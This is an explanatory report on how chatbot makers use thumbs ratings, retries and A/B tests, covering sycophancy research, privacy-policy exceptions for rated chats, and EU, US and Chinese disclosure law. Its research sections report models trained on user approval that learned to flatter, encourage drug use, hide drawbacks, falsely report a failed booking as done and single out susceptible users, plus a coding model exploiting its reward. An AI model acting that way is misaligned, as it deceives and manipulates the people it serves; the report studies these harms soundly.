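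Sharma and colleagues point out that a rating covers a whole conversation, so it does not show which reply the user liked. They also could not see how the same person would have rated a different reply. Someone who liked a ready-made message to an ex-partner might have been just as pleased with questions that helped them write their own. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. The ratings therefore don't prove that users prefer to give up their judgment, but they do suggest that a company can't rely on thumbs-down ratings to learn when users are doing so.

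The researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, had Claude write 32 replies to each, and let the reward model choose among them. Giving it more replies to choose from barely changed how often it chose a disempowering one. The reward model therefore showed little of the bias found in raw thumbs ratings, but it did not correct the problem either.

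### Training on simulated approval

Before the GPT-4o episode, researchers had tried training a model only on users' approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. They had it talk to simulated users, used another model to predict whether each user would press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and trained Llama to give more of the kind of reply that was approved. They then repeated the cycle with the updated model.

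Harmful behavior appeared within a few cycles. When simulated users said they wanted to take drugs or steal, the model learned to encourage them. When they were undecided about trying something harmful, it learned to leave out the drawbacks. It agreed with users' political views, no matter how extreme. In a travel-booking task, the software returned an error that users could not see, and the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip.

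Few real users would approve of encouragement to take drugs, so the researchers ran another version of the counseling task in which as few as 2 percent of users responded well to harmful encouragement. These users' background information suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice.

Some invented numbers show why approval training can produce this result. Suppose the susceptible 2 percent approve of encouragement 90 percent of the time and of sensible advice 30 percent of the time, while everyone else approves of encouragement 10 percent of the time and of sensible advice 70 percent of the time:

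| What the model does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 11.6% |
| Advises everyone sensibly | 69.2% |
| Encourages only the susceptible 2% | 70.4% |

Treating the two groups differently earns the highest reward, so training favors it if the model can tell them apart. Average approval rises by only 1.2 percentage points, and an A/B test would record this as a slight improvement.

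Two attempts to prevent the harmful behavior had limited success. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce it but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Filtering out bad conversations with another model worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

These experiments are now dated. They used one small model and simulated users whose weaknesses the researchers had written into their descriptions. Williams and colleagues describe some of the feedback as unrealistic for most people, but argue that a susceptible minority is enough to cause harm. Later work has made some of their findings more plausible. The booking task resembles Kongsilp's simulation, in which customers thanked an assistant for work it had not done, and Cursor's Composer found ways to exploit its reward when its users were real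 programmers.

There is also newer evidence that chatbots answer differently depending on the information they have about the user. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) sent 14 models messages designed to draw out unwarranted agreement. Adding a profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Adding an earlier personal conversation also raised it, even when the conversation was someone else's, while adding a long impersonal text slightly lowered it. This fits OpenAI's observation that memory can sometimes make sycophancy worse. But none of these studies shows that a chatbot in public use has learned from thumbs ratings to single out susceptible people.

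### How much of the flattery comes from ratings

User approval may get too much of the blame for sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of three open models' training. Developers train a model first on large amounts of text, then on examples of good answers, then on preference data. By the end of the second stage, the models already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

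In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that different kinds of sycophancy appear at different stages of training. Models trained only on the initial text already shifted toward a wrong answer when the question included someone's claim that it was right, but they mostly kept an answer they had already given when a user objected without offering a reason. Giving in to such objections appeared after the later stages of training, which include both example answers and preference data.

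These studies don't rule out thumbs ratings as a cause of sycophancy, because they examined small open models and not a product that trains on its own users' reactions. Yang and colleagues also note that larger models that had been through preference training wrote many of the example answers. Some of the sycophancy they trace to the examples could therefore have come indirectly from people's preferences.

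It also matters whose preferences a company collects. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three sets of preference data and counted how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the rejected one did, then subtracted how often it agreed less. A positive number means that people leaned toward agreement:

| Type of claim by the user | Crowdworkers (HH-RLHF) | Website users (Chatbot Arena) | Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) |
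|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Correct factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is harmless, because people also prefer agreement when they are right. The 23.4-point figure for Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two chatbots' answers, is worrying. Of the three groups, these voters are the most like ordinary users giving feedback, and they favored agreement most strongly when the user was morally in the wrong. The groups also rated different questions and answers, so differences between the voters don't fully explain the gap.

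User signals are also valuable, as the Claude Code repairs and Cursor's A/B test showed. OpenAI still describes thumbs ratings as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Feedback also helped its staff recognize the faulty GPT-4o update. A company that ignored these signals would miss faults that its own tests don't find. Approval of a bad answer is the harder problem, because the user hasn't noticed a fault to report.

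### What "we use your data" leaves out

People who notice that a chatbot flatters them rarely connect the flattery with ratings. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that only about 0.05 percent of the discussion it examined named RLHF as the main cause. Many users instead suspected that companies made chatbots flatter people to keep them engaged. Both explanations can be true, since a company decides which reactions to reward.

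Users would not learn about the connection between ratings and flattery from a notice that reads "we use your data to improve our services." That wording suggests a privacy issue, and someone who reads it may opt out of training to keep their conversations private. The chatbot will be just as flattering afterward, because other people's ratings have already shaped it.

The missing information would also help users judge how far to trust an answer. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often called the sycophantic chatbots "objective", "fair" or "honest", and in one experiment the replies had more influence on people who considered the source objective. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not reduce its effect on their judgment, so labelling replies as AI-generated is probably not enough. The company could tell users more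 specifically that it trains the chatbot partly to give answers people approve of. Someone who asks whether they were right to stop speaking to their sister, and is told they were, could then consider that earlier users may have rewarded the chatbot for agreeing.

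## What companies tell users about feedback

A user could learn what happens to a thumbs rating in four places: beside the button, in the form that may open after the click, on the settings page, and in the privacy policy. The best evidence on the first two comes from an October 2026 study by Frik and colleagues, a team of academic researchers and eBay staff.

The team inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features and found that 32 let users give feedback on those features. These included chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, shopping assistants such as Amazon's Rufus, and six of eBay's own tools. Next, 24 eBay experts in fields such as design, law and privacy each scored three products on 11 criteria, including whether the feedback button was easy to find and the wording was clear. Finally, 13 eBay buyers and sellers tried out a prototype feedback tool in one-hour interviews.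 Each imagined a problem, such as an offensive or inaccurate answer, and showed how they would report it.

The study is better at identifying problems than at measuring how common they are, which was not its aim. It covered only free products available in English, and some may have changed since its published screenshots were taken in March 2025. eBay funded the work, employed two of the four authors and edited the paper to protect confidential information. The academic researchers ran the interviews themselves to reduce bias, but all the interviewees were eBay users.

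### The button and the form

Many products show thumbs icons with no text. If there is a label, it can be as vague as "Report" or "How'd we do?" Interviewees disagreed about whether they were rating the answer they had just seen or the whole feature. Some assumed the thumbs only counted votes, so they looked elsewhere when they wanted to report something serious.

Most of the products did not indicate what would happen to the feedback. Users could not tell whether it would train the system for everyone or only adjust their own recommendations. They also could not tell who would see it, or whether the company would receive just the last prompt or the whole chat, along with details such as their user ID.

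Some feedback forms included a disclaimer, but it was rarely complete or clear. It usually appeared only after the user clicked the thumbs-up or thumbs-down icon, and some products had already sent the rating by then. A user who clicked the icon and closed the form may have sent a rating without seeing any explanation. "Learn more" links usually led to general privacy pages that rarely explained what happens to feedback, and some mobile versions left out the disclaimer.

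Many products also didn't let users edit or withdraw feedback they had sent by mistake. In some, a second click turned a filled thumb back into an empty one, but nothing explained whether this deleted the rating. Interviewees found this confusing, and some said they would take it for a glitch.

OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* shows a feedback form that tells the user OpenAI may use the current chat to improve and train its models. The page is for developers who test models in OpenAI's Playground, where a thumbs-down button appears only if the owner of the organization's account has switched it on. Clicking the button gives the developer the option to share the conversation up to that point.

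Many of the 13 people Frik and colleagues interviewed already expected a thumbs-down to send the AI's answer and the exchange that led to it. Only two mentioned information they had not typed in, such as their location or purchase history. One was unhappy that a record of the session would also be sent, partly because it was unclear how far back the record would reach. These are only examples from a small sample, but they suggest that users may expect some context to be sent with a rating but not know how much.

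### The settings page and the policy

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let individual users opt out of having their conversations used for training, but all three make an exception for conversations on which the user gives feedback. They differ in how easy the exception is to find.

ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on by default for personal accounts. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, updated in early November 2026, explains the exception in the last answer of its FAQ, far below the instructions for turning the setting off. An OpenAI help page from August 2026 also explains it, but a page with the same title on the company's policy site, dated March 13, 2026, does not. That page states only that after an opt-out, "new conversations will not be used to train our models."

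The data controls section of OpenAI's *US privacy policy*, dated May 18, 2026, tells users that they can "easily choose" whether OpenAI trains on their content. It does not mention the exception either, so two careful readers could understand the setting differently depending on which page they read.

Besides feedback, OpenAI may train on sessions in its Trusted Access programs, which support more sensitive work such as cybersecurity, even when the user has opted out. Codex, its coding tool, has a separate setting for additional data from the user's coding environment, and opting out in ChatGPT does not change it.

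Anthropic's equivalent setting is called "Help improve Claude". In August 2025 the company began asking Free, Pro and Max users whether it could train on their new and resumed chats. According to MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025), users had to choose by September 28 to keep using Claude. Anthropic later moved the deadline to October 8. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes the new terms as a move from opt-in to opt-out. The terms already allowed Anthropic to use material that people reported through its feedback tools, whatever they had chosen.

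The exception is still in the privacy policy that took effect on July 8, 2026. ConductAtlas, an independent service that tracks companies' terms, has published that version beside the one from January. Under both, even after an opt-out, Anthropic "will use" conversations to improve its models if the user has "explicitly reported" them, for example through a feedback tool. Someone who presses thumbs-up because they liked a recipe probably would not think they had reported the conversation.

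In January, Anthropic's policy said it "will store" the whole conversation when a user rates an answer. In July, this became "may store", and ConductAtlas' *Feedback storage of full conversation* found the same wording in a version captured on September 12. That record also describes the summer update as expanding the exceptions to the opt-out, but the side-by-side text shows that the January policy already contained them.

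As of June 2026, Anthropic's consumer help page opens with a list of three circumstances in which the company uses people's chats. The list omits thumbs ratings, which the page covers further down under a separate heading. In the summary of the July changes in its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, Anthropic assures people that they can control whether their conversations improve its models, but does not mention the exception.

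Google is the clearest of the three about the exception. Its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, updated on August 10, 2026, says that when the Keep Activity setting is off, future chats won't train Google's models "unless you choose to send Google feedback." The exception is in the same sentence as the promise, so readers are unlikely to miss it.

When someone with Keep Activity off sends feedback, Google also takes the last 24 hours of their chats, along with any files they uploaded and any data from connected apps in those chats. If a user complains about a recipe in the evening, Google could also receive a conversation from that morning about a medical test. When a user opts out, Gemini loses access to some connected apps, such as Google Workspace.

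The table compares the rules for individual accounts, using pages from March to November 2026 for OpenAI, June to September for Anthropic, and August for Google:

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company may take with the feedback | The entire conversation | The entire conversation, without raw data from connected services | With Keep Activity off, the last 24 hours of chats, including uploads and connected-app data |
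| Training after an opt-out | OpenAI may train on it | Anthropic may train on it, according to the help page; the policy has "will use" | Google may use it to develop its machine-learning technology |
| How long the company keeps it | The policy's section on retention sets no fixed period for feedback | 5 years | Up to 3 years |
| Review by people | Not covered on the help pages about training | Not covered on the help page about feedback | Yes, by trained teams |
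| Separation from the account | OpenAI reduces personal information in training data | Anthropic removes the link to the user ID before using it | Google disconnects reviewed feedback from the account |

People at the companies with the two cells marked "not covered" may still read rated conversations. A conversation separated from an account is still not anonymous if the user typed a name or an employer into it.

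Business customers often get more protection. In Gemini Notebook, Google promises not to train on the content of Workspace accounts or have people review it, even when an employee clicks thumbs up or thumbs down. Anthropic applies the feedback exception to business accounts, but the owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can remove the feedback buttons for everyone with the "Rate chats" setting. Individual users who want the same protection have to avoid pressing the buttons.

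### Should a rating override an opt-out?

The main argument for the exception is that a fault report needs its context. Suppose a user mentions a penicillin allergy, and twenty messages later the chatbot suggests amoxicillin, a kind of penicillin. A reviewer who saw only the last answer could miss the mistake. Google gives a similar reason for collecting recent chats. It adds that human review helps it identify and address the problems people raise, and that the law sometimes requires such review. Most of the eBay users also thought a record of the session could help resolve an issue, and some even wanted the company to have their user ID so that it could contact them.

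A company can also argue that the user has made a new choice by voluntarily rating one conversation. The setting is a general rule, and people often make exceptions to their own general rules.

Someone who turned off training had to find the setting and could at least read its label. Clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button takes a second, and most of the products that Frik and colleagues examined didn't explain what the click would send. If a company lets the click override the setting because it is more recent, it gives more weight to the less informed choice.

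The need for context also does not justify everything the companies allow themselves to do with a conversation. Staff have to read the conversation to investigate the amoxicillin answer, but they do not necessarily have to train on it or keep it for years. Investigation and training can overlap, because developers may repair a fault by training on examples like the one that failed, but they could often write a new example about a drug allergy without using the patient's own words.

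Giving feedback can also make a company keep a user's data for much longer. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, as it stood in July 2026, the company erases a deleted chat from its storage systems within 30 days but keeps feedback data for five years. Google normally keeps Gemini chats for 72 hours when Keep Activity is off, but it can keep reviewed feedback and the related conversations for three years.

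The argument from context is weakest for a thumbs-up, because users who give one are not normally reporting a fault. A reviewer may occasionally spot dangerous advice that a user liked, but a company will mostly want a liked conversation for training, which the user declined, or for measuring performance. OpenAI and Anthropic still apply the exception to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alike.

It is unclear how many other companies have such a rule. ConductAtlas counts provisions of this type on 286 of the 343 platforms it tracks, but the category seems to be much wider than ratings. One of its examples, from the video generator Kling AI, is about collecting browsing data.

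Zed, a code editor with AI features, does not store users' conversations with its AI by default. It tells users that they can opt in "per conversation by rating a response", and that it does not store unrated conversations. A ChatGPT user who has opted out of training is in a similar position, since OpenAI may train on the conversations they rate and generally not on the others. But Zed presents the rating as a way of sharing the conversation, while OpenAI mentions the sharing as an exception to a setting. This suggests that the objection is mostly about what people know when they click, rather than the rule itself, and that it would be much weaker if the button made the consequence clear.

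### Signals without a button

People can avoid rating answers, but they cannot use a chatbot without clicking, trying again or leaving. Privacy policies cover this behavior in very general terms. OpenAI's "Usage Data" includes the features people use, the actions they take and when they submit feedback. Anthropic's July policy, as ConductAtlas reproduces it, includes the links people click and the pages they view. Google lists interaction logs and performance metrics. All three companies list improving their services as one use of the personal data they collect.

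This wording is broad enough to cover almost any user signal, so people can learn very little from it about which ones matter. Switching between models in ChatGPT was an "action", for example, but nobody could have worked out from that word that switching helped to train the router. Google is a little more specific. In a passage on its legal grounds in the European Union and the United Kingdom, it gives "learning how to route requests to new models" as an example of how it uses data from Gemini.

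The opt-outs may not cover these signals. OpenAI lets users choose whether it trains on their "Content", which covers prompts and uploads, but it defines Usage Data as a separate category. Anthropic's opt-out applies to "Inputs and Outputs". A reply such as "no, I meant in kilograms" is content, so the opt-out covers it, but a click on the button for another answer looks more like usage data. The policies do not show that either company trains models on such clicks, but users could not rely on the wording of the opt-out to prevent it.

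The same is true of A/B tests. OpenAI's list of purposes includes improving its services and conducting research, and Google's includes measuring performance. These purposes could cover an experiment comparing two versions of a chatbot, though neither list mentions one. OpenAI explained much more about its A/B tests in its posts on the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but few people would look there to find out whether they might be in one.

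Cursor, which trains its coding model on programmers' reactions, is more direct. According to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company may use prompts, code and "editor actions" to train its models when Privacy Mode is off. Accepting or deleting a suggested edit is presumably an editor action, so the phrase comes close to naming the signals that Cursor turns into reward. A programmer still could not tell from it that deleting an edit may count against the model, or that a retrained version could arrive within hours. ConductAtlas recorded the same wording on September 9, 2026, along with a promise not to train on customer data when Privacy Mode is on.

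Cursor's other documents make its position harder to follow. Its September 3 terms, as ConductAtlas quotes them, rule out training on users' content unless those users have "explicitly agreed". This fits the overview only if having Privacy Mode off counts as explicit agreement. According to ConductAtlas, the privacy policy, last updated in May, also has a separate exception for material that users report "as Feedback". Zed asks for this kind of permission separately. According to its documentation, Zed uses data to improve its AI features only if people share it by rating a response or opt in to a program that collects training data for its edit predictions.

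Individual users can therefore refuse some signals through a setting, while for others they have to avoid the action itself:

| Signal | Where the company discloses it | Whether the user can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs rating in ChatGPT | Help pages on training and data controls | Only by not rating; the training opt-out does not apply |
| Thumbs rating in Claude, personal account | Privacy policy and help pages | Only by not rating; the training opt-out does not apply |
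| Thumbs rating in Claude, business account | Help page for business products | By not rating, or if the plan's owner removes the buttons |
| Feedback in Gemini apps | Privacy notice, including the description of Keep Activity | Only by not sending feedback; turning off Keep Activity does not prevent its use |
| Follow-up message in ChatGPT or Claude | Privacy policy and help pages, as part of the conversation | Yes, through the training setting, unless the user rates the conversation or another exception applies |
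| Clicks and other actions in ChatGPT | Privacy policy, as "Usage Data" | Unclear; the training opt-out refers only to "Content" |
| Editor actions in Cursor | Data use overview | Yes, by turning on Privacy Mode |
| Rating in Zed | Documentation on AI and privacy | Yes, by not rating; Zed does not store unrated conversations by default |

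## What the law requires companies to disclose

In the European Union, a company that trains a chatbot on a logged-in user's reactions must tell the user so. The notice does not have to appear beside the thumbs button or explain how the reactions will change the chatbot. US federal law mostly requires companies to keep their own promises. China requires separate consent only for sensitive information that people share with services such as AI companions.

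### What companies must tell European users

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, applies to *personal data*, any information relating to an identifiable person. A thumbs-down stored under someone's account is personal data, and so is a record that they clicked to get another answer.

Article 13 covers data that a company collects from the people concerned. When it collects the data, the company has to explain, among other things, what it will use the data for, its legal basis and how long it will keep the data. Training is a use, so the company has to disclose it. If it later decides to train on data it collected for another purpose, it has to tell people before it starts. But Article 13 does not expressly require a list of the actions a company records, so a policy can mention training without mentioning retries.

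Disclosures also have to be clearly worded. European regulators' 2018 guidelines on transparency give "We may use your personal data to develop new services" as an example of a poor notice, because readers can't tell what the services are or how the data will help. "We use your data to improve our services" is unclear for much the same reason.

The GDPR also requires a legal basis for each use. For training on user reactions, the likeliest are consent, which must be specific and informed, and *legitimate interest*, which lets a company proceed without asking if its reasons are good enough. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains how to test this for AI models. The EDPB, or European Data Protection Board, brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. A company has to meet three conditions:

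1. Its interest is lawful, precisely stated and real. Developing a chatbot to assist users can qualify.
2. It needs the data for that purpose, and no less intrusive method would work.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh its own interest.

The third condition depends partly on what people can reasonably expect. According to the EDPB, a company can't assume that users expect training just because its privacy policy mentions it. Regulators may also consider whether the data will personalize only one user's service or change it for everyone. This distinction is useful for thumbs ratings because someone who thinks a rating adjusts only their own chatbot doesn't expect it to train everyone else's.

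A 2023 ruling by the EU's highest court shows how the third condition can count against a company. Germany's competition authority had restricted how Meta combined people's data from different services and websites. In a passage the EDPB quotes, the court accepted that "product improvement" might be a legitimate interest, but doubted that it could outweigh users' rights when the processing was so extensive and users could not reasonably expect it. Meta gave users more control over how it combines their data, then withdrew its appeal in October 2024, which ended the case. A chatbot company that trains only on ratings would have a stronger argument, because it collects far less data and users at least know they pressed a button.

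A company that relies on legitimate interest must also tell users, clearly and separately from other information, that they have a right to object. Users can object for reasons related to their own situation, and the company must then stop processing their data unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

The right to object could be a problem for companies that train on rated conversations after a user has opted out. If the user has formally objected to training, the company needs compelling grounds or another legal basis, such as consent, to train on the conversation. Pressing an unlabeled rating icon is weak evidence of informed consent. However, turning off a training setting may not count as a formal objection, since a company may offer the setting voluntarily.

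Objecting is most useful before training begins. The EDPB suggests, as an optional safeguard, that companies wait a reasonable time between collecting data and training on it, so that people can exercise their rights. Cursor's five-hour training cycle would leave little time for this, although its users can turn on Privacy Mode beforehand.

### Changes under negotiation

The EU may soon make it easier to rely on legitimate interest. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The amendments to the AI Act took effect in July 2026, but those to the GDPR are not yet law.

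The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on October 21, 2026. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a new Article 88bis would explicitly allow companies to process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. Many companies already rely on this basis for training, but its legality has been disputed. The European Parliament is unlikely to settle its position before February 2027, and the two institutions must then agree on a text.

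The privacy campaign group noyb argues in *AI* that the Council's version would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful. It adds that the text's mention of the right to object offers no new protection, because that right would apply anyway. Even if noyb is right, the article would change whether a company may train without asking users, but would not by itself change whether the company has to tell them.

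White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council also rejected a Commission proposal to narrow the definition of personal data. Companies often store users' clicks under a code instead of a name, and a narrower definition could have put some of those records outside the GDPR.

### Public summaries of training data

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones.

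Providers fill in a standard form from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form covers several sources of data, including public datasets, material scraped from websites and user data, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Under user data, providers state whether they trained on people's interactions with the model or with their other products, and describe those products in general terms. The required detail varies by source, partly to protect trade secrets.

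A reader can therefore find out that a company trained on its users' data, but probably not whether a thumbs-up counted for more than a retry. If the company used ratings only to choose between two finished models, it could argue that the ratings were not training content and leave them out of its disclosure.

California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, may cover more of these cases. It requires developers of generative AI offered to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including the sources, when the data was collected and whether it includes personal information. The law's definition of training includes testing and fine-tuning, so the summary might have to cover ratings that a developer used only to compare versions.

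Developers must also update the summary before releasing a version that performs materially differently, including because of retraining. This rule suits occasional large releases better than Cursor's frequent updates to Composer. A single five-hour update may change the model too little to require a revised summary, even if a month of updates makes an obvious difference.

### Feeds and deceptive design

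The EU has stricter disclosure rules for feeds than for chatbots. Under Article 27 of its Digital Services Act (DSA), online platforms that recommend content must describe the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms, in plain language. The description must include the criteria that matter most, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options users have for changing the parameters. A video app that ranks mainly by watch time therefore has to tell users so, though it does not have to publish the exact weights.

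The DSA exempts small companies from this requirement. It also defines an online platform as a service that stores users' content and spreads it to the public, which a chatbot does not do in a private conversation. The DSA therefore entitles people scrolling through videos to learn how much watch time matters, but gives no similar right to people rating a chatbot's answers.

Article 25 of the DSA bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate people or seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It applies only to online platforms, and it excludes practices that the GDPR or EU consumer law already covers. Within those limits, it might apply to a button that sends a rating before any explanation appears. But a complaint that a feedback button collected personal data without proper notice would probably go to a privacy regulator.

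### Broken promises in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies largely on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions.

This can apply when a company quietly rewrites its terms. In *AI (and other) Companies* (2024), the FTC warned against adopting looser data practices, such as starting to train AI on customers' data, and disclosing them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment". The warning is guidance, not a new rule, but it builds on an older case. According to Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024), the FTC charged Gateway Learning, the company behind the Hooked on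 Phonics reading program, with changing its privacy policy so that it could share customers' data without notifying them or getting their consent. Gateway settled in 2004.

A company is in a much safer position if it announces new terms and asks people to choose, as Anthropic did in 2025.

A more recent case concerned the dating app OkCupid. According to the FTC, OkCupid's privacy policy promised to share personal information only with certain kinds of partner, or after giving users a chance to opt out, but the company gave nearly three million user photos, along with location and other data, to an unrelated company. OkCupid's founders had invested in that company. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) identifies the recipient as Clarifai, which develops facial recognition systems and needs pictures of real faces to train them.

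In spring 2026, OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas agreed to a proposed settlement that would bar them from misrepresenting how they use personal data or how their privacy controls work. The FTC filed it with a federal court in Texas, and it will take effect if a judge approves it. The FTC's summary of the terms does not mention paying users or deleting systems trained on the photos. The complaint dates the sharing to 2014, about 12 years before the settlement.

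The case involved secret sharing rather than training on feedback, but the term on privacy controls is relevant to ratings. If a company told users that a setting stops training but did not mention an exception for rated conversations, the FTC could ask whether the omission misled them. The answer would depend on how reasonable users understood the setting and how clearly the company disclosed the exception elsewhere. The FTC prefers to work case by case, one of its commissioners told a conference covered by IAPP (2026), so companies have little advance guidance on this.

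States can require more disclosure. California's consumer privacy law requires larger businesses to tell people, at or before collection, which categories of personal information they collect and why. A category as broad as "internet activity" can cover many kinds of clicks, so people may not learn from the notice which ones are recorded.

### Consent for AI companions in China

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on July 15, 2026. They apply to services that imitate a human personality and provide ongoing emotional interaction, such as AI companions. Under Article 16, providers may not train on sensitive personal information from users' interactions without consent separate from agreement to the general terms of service, unless another law allows it. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) translates the article into Japanese.

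According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the draft went further and would have required each user's consent before a provider trained on any interaction data, the most burdensome of its operating requirements. Chinese privacy law treats information about health, religious beliefs and financial accounts, among other things, as sensitive. Under the final version, a provider therefore needs separate consent to train on a user's description of their depression, but probably not on a heart emoji after a joke.

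China's rules do not cover most everyday chatbot use. They exclude customer service, question answering and work assistants that do not involve ongoing emotional interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when a violation endangers someone's life or health and causes harm. Regulators can also order a company to stop providing the service, which would be a bigger threat to a large company.

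The rules also limit what training on approval may produce. Article 8 bans services from pandering to users to the point of causing emotional dependence or addiction and damaging their real relationships. Article 10 prohibits providers from making dependence a goal of the service. These provisions address harms that flattering chatbots can cause, and they apply even if users know nothing about the training. Providers must assess how they handle training data, but they report the results to regulators, not users.

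### One user, three actions

Suppose Marta, who lives in Spain, is logged in to a chatbot and asks for help with a tax form. The answer is wrong, so she presses thumbs-down and then clicks for another answer. She does not know that the company has put her in an A/B test of a new version and is comparing how often people in each group retry. EU law treats the three actions as follows:

| | What is clear | What depends on whether the data is personal | What the company need not explain |
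|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down | If the company trains on personal data, it must disclose this | The GDPR covers a rating linked to Marta, but not an anonymous total | How much the rating counts and how it changes later answers |
| Retry | The same duty applies | The GDPR covers a click stored under her account, but not a count of all retries | That it treats a retry as a sign of a bad answer |
| A/B test | If the company uses her personal data for testing, it must disclose that purpose | The GDPR covers her test group and clicks, but usually not the groups' averages | That she is in this test, which version she has, and what the company decides afterward |

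Removing Marta's user ID from the thumbs-down may not make it anonymous, since the rated conversation could contain her tax number. Even if the company later anonymizes everything, it still had to inform her when it collected her personal data.

The retry has the same legal status, but Marta is less likely to realize that the company can use it to train the chatbot. In theory this strengthens her position, because a company relying on legitimate interest has to consider what she can reasonably expect. But she is also less likely to complain about a use she has never heard of.

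The A/B test is the hardest of the three to discover. Marta has a right to request a copy of her personal data, and the copy should normally include her test group if the company stored it with her account. But she would have to think to ask, and she would learn little from a label such as "group B".

If Marta lived in Texas, the main question under federal law for all three actions would be whether the company had misled her. US rules on consent to research mostly cover federally funded studies, so they would not usually apply to a company's product test. China's rules for AI companions would not cover a chatbot that only answers questions about tax forms.

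None of these disclosure rules deals well with how one user's rating affects other people. The GDPR mainly protects people whose data a company uses. If reactions like Marta's teach the chatbot to give vaguer tax advice, another user who gets a useless answer cannot object to the training under the GDPR, because the company did not train on that user's data.

Unlawfully collected ratings can also continue to affect a chatbot's answers after the ratings themselves are gone. According to the EDPB, if a company trains a model unlawfully but can show that the finished model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running the model as long as this involves no personal data. Regulators can still penalize the company for the training.

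## How people act when told that their behavior trains a system

Disclosure rules are meant to protect users, but telling users about training can also change the reactions a company collects. Researchers have tested this by telling some people that a system would learn from their behavior and comparing them with people who were told nothing or something different. Knowing about the training usually changed what people did, but not always in the way that served them best.

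Users give *naive feedback* when they react only to the item in front of them, for example by skipping a cat video because it is dull. They give *strategic feedback* when they choose a reaction partly for its expected effect on what the system will do later, for example by skipping a cat video they would enjoy so that their feed doesn't fill up with cats. The company's log records the same skip in both cases.

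### Rating songs for an algorithm

For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues built a music player to look for strategic feedback. They recruited 750 people online and analyzed data from 657, excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Each person had two five-minute listening sessions, in which they could like, dislike, skip or restart songs, or jump to a different point in a song.

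At the start, the researchers gave half the participants a personal reason to care about their feedback by telling them that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. They told the other half that the study aimed to find out what music the general population likes.

In the first session, everyone was supposed to use the player as they would use Spotify or Pandora. Before the second session, each participant received one of three instructions at random:

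- Carry on as you would on Spotify or Pandora, with no explanation of how the algorithm learns.
- The algorithm will now pay more attention to your likes and dislikes.
- The algorithm will now pay more attention to how long you listen to each song.

Each participant received one of two study descriptions and one of three instructions, which made six groups. The player actually chose songs at random in both sessions, whatever participants did, so differences between the groups came from what people believed about the algorithm and not from the music.

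In the second session, people who had heard that likes and dislikes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average. Those who had heard that listening time mattered rated only 6.4. The table shows the effect of each instruction compared with no explanation, and the effect of expecting recommendations compared with not expecting them:

| | Told that likes matter | Told that listening time matters | Expected recommendations |
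|---|---|---|---|
| Songs rated | +2.9 | −3.0 | +3.6 |
| Songs skipped within five seconds | No significant change | No significant change | +3.0 |
| Other clicks on the player | No significant change | No significant change | +6.9 |
| Average listening time per song | No significant change | No significant change | Shorter |
| Variation in listening time | Smaller, but not significantly | Larger, but not significantly | Smaller |

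The drop in ratings is the most interesting result because the instruction about listening time didn't mention ratings. Participants seem to have arrived believing that music services learn from likes, and to have rated fewer songs once they heard that something else counted. The people who received no explanation therefore also had beliefs about the algorithm, and were probably acting on what they had picked up from Spotify.

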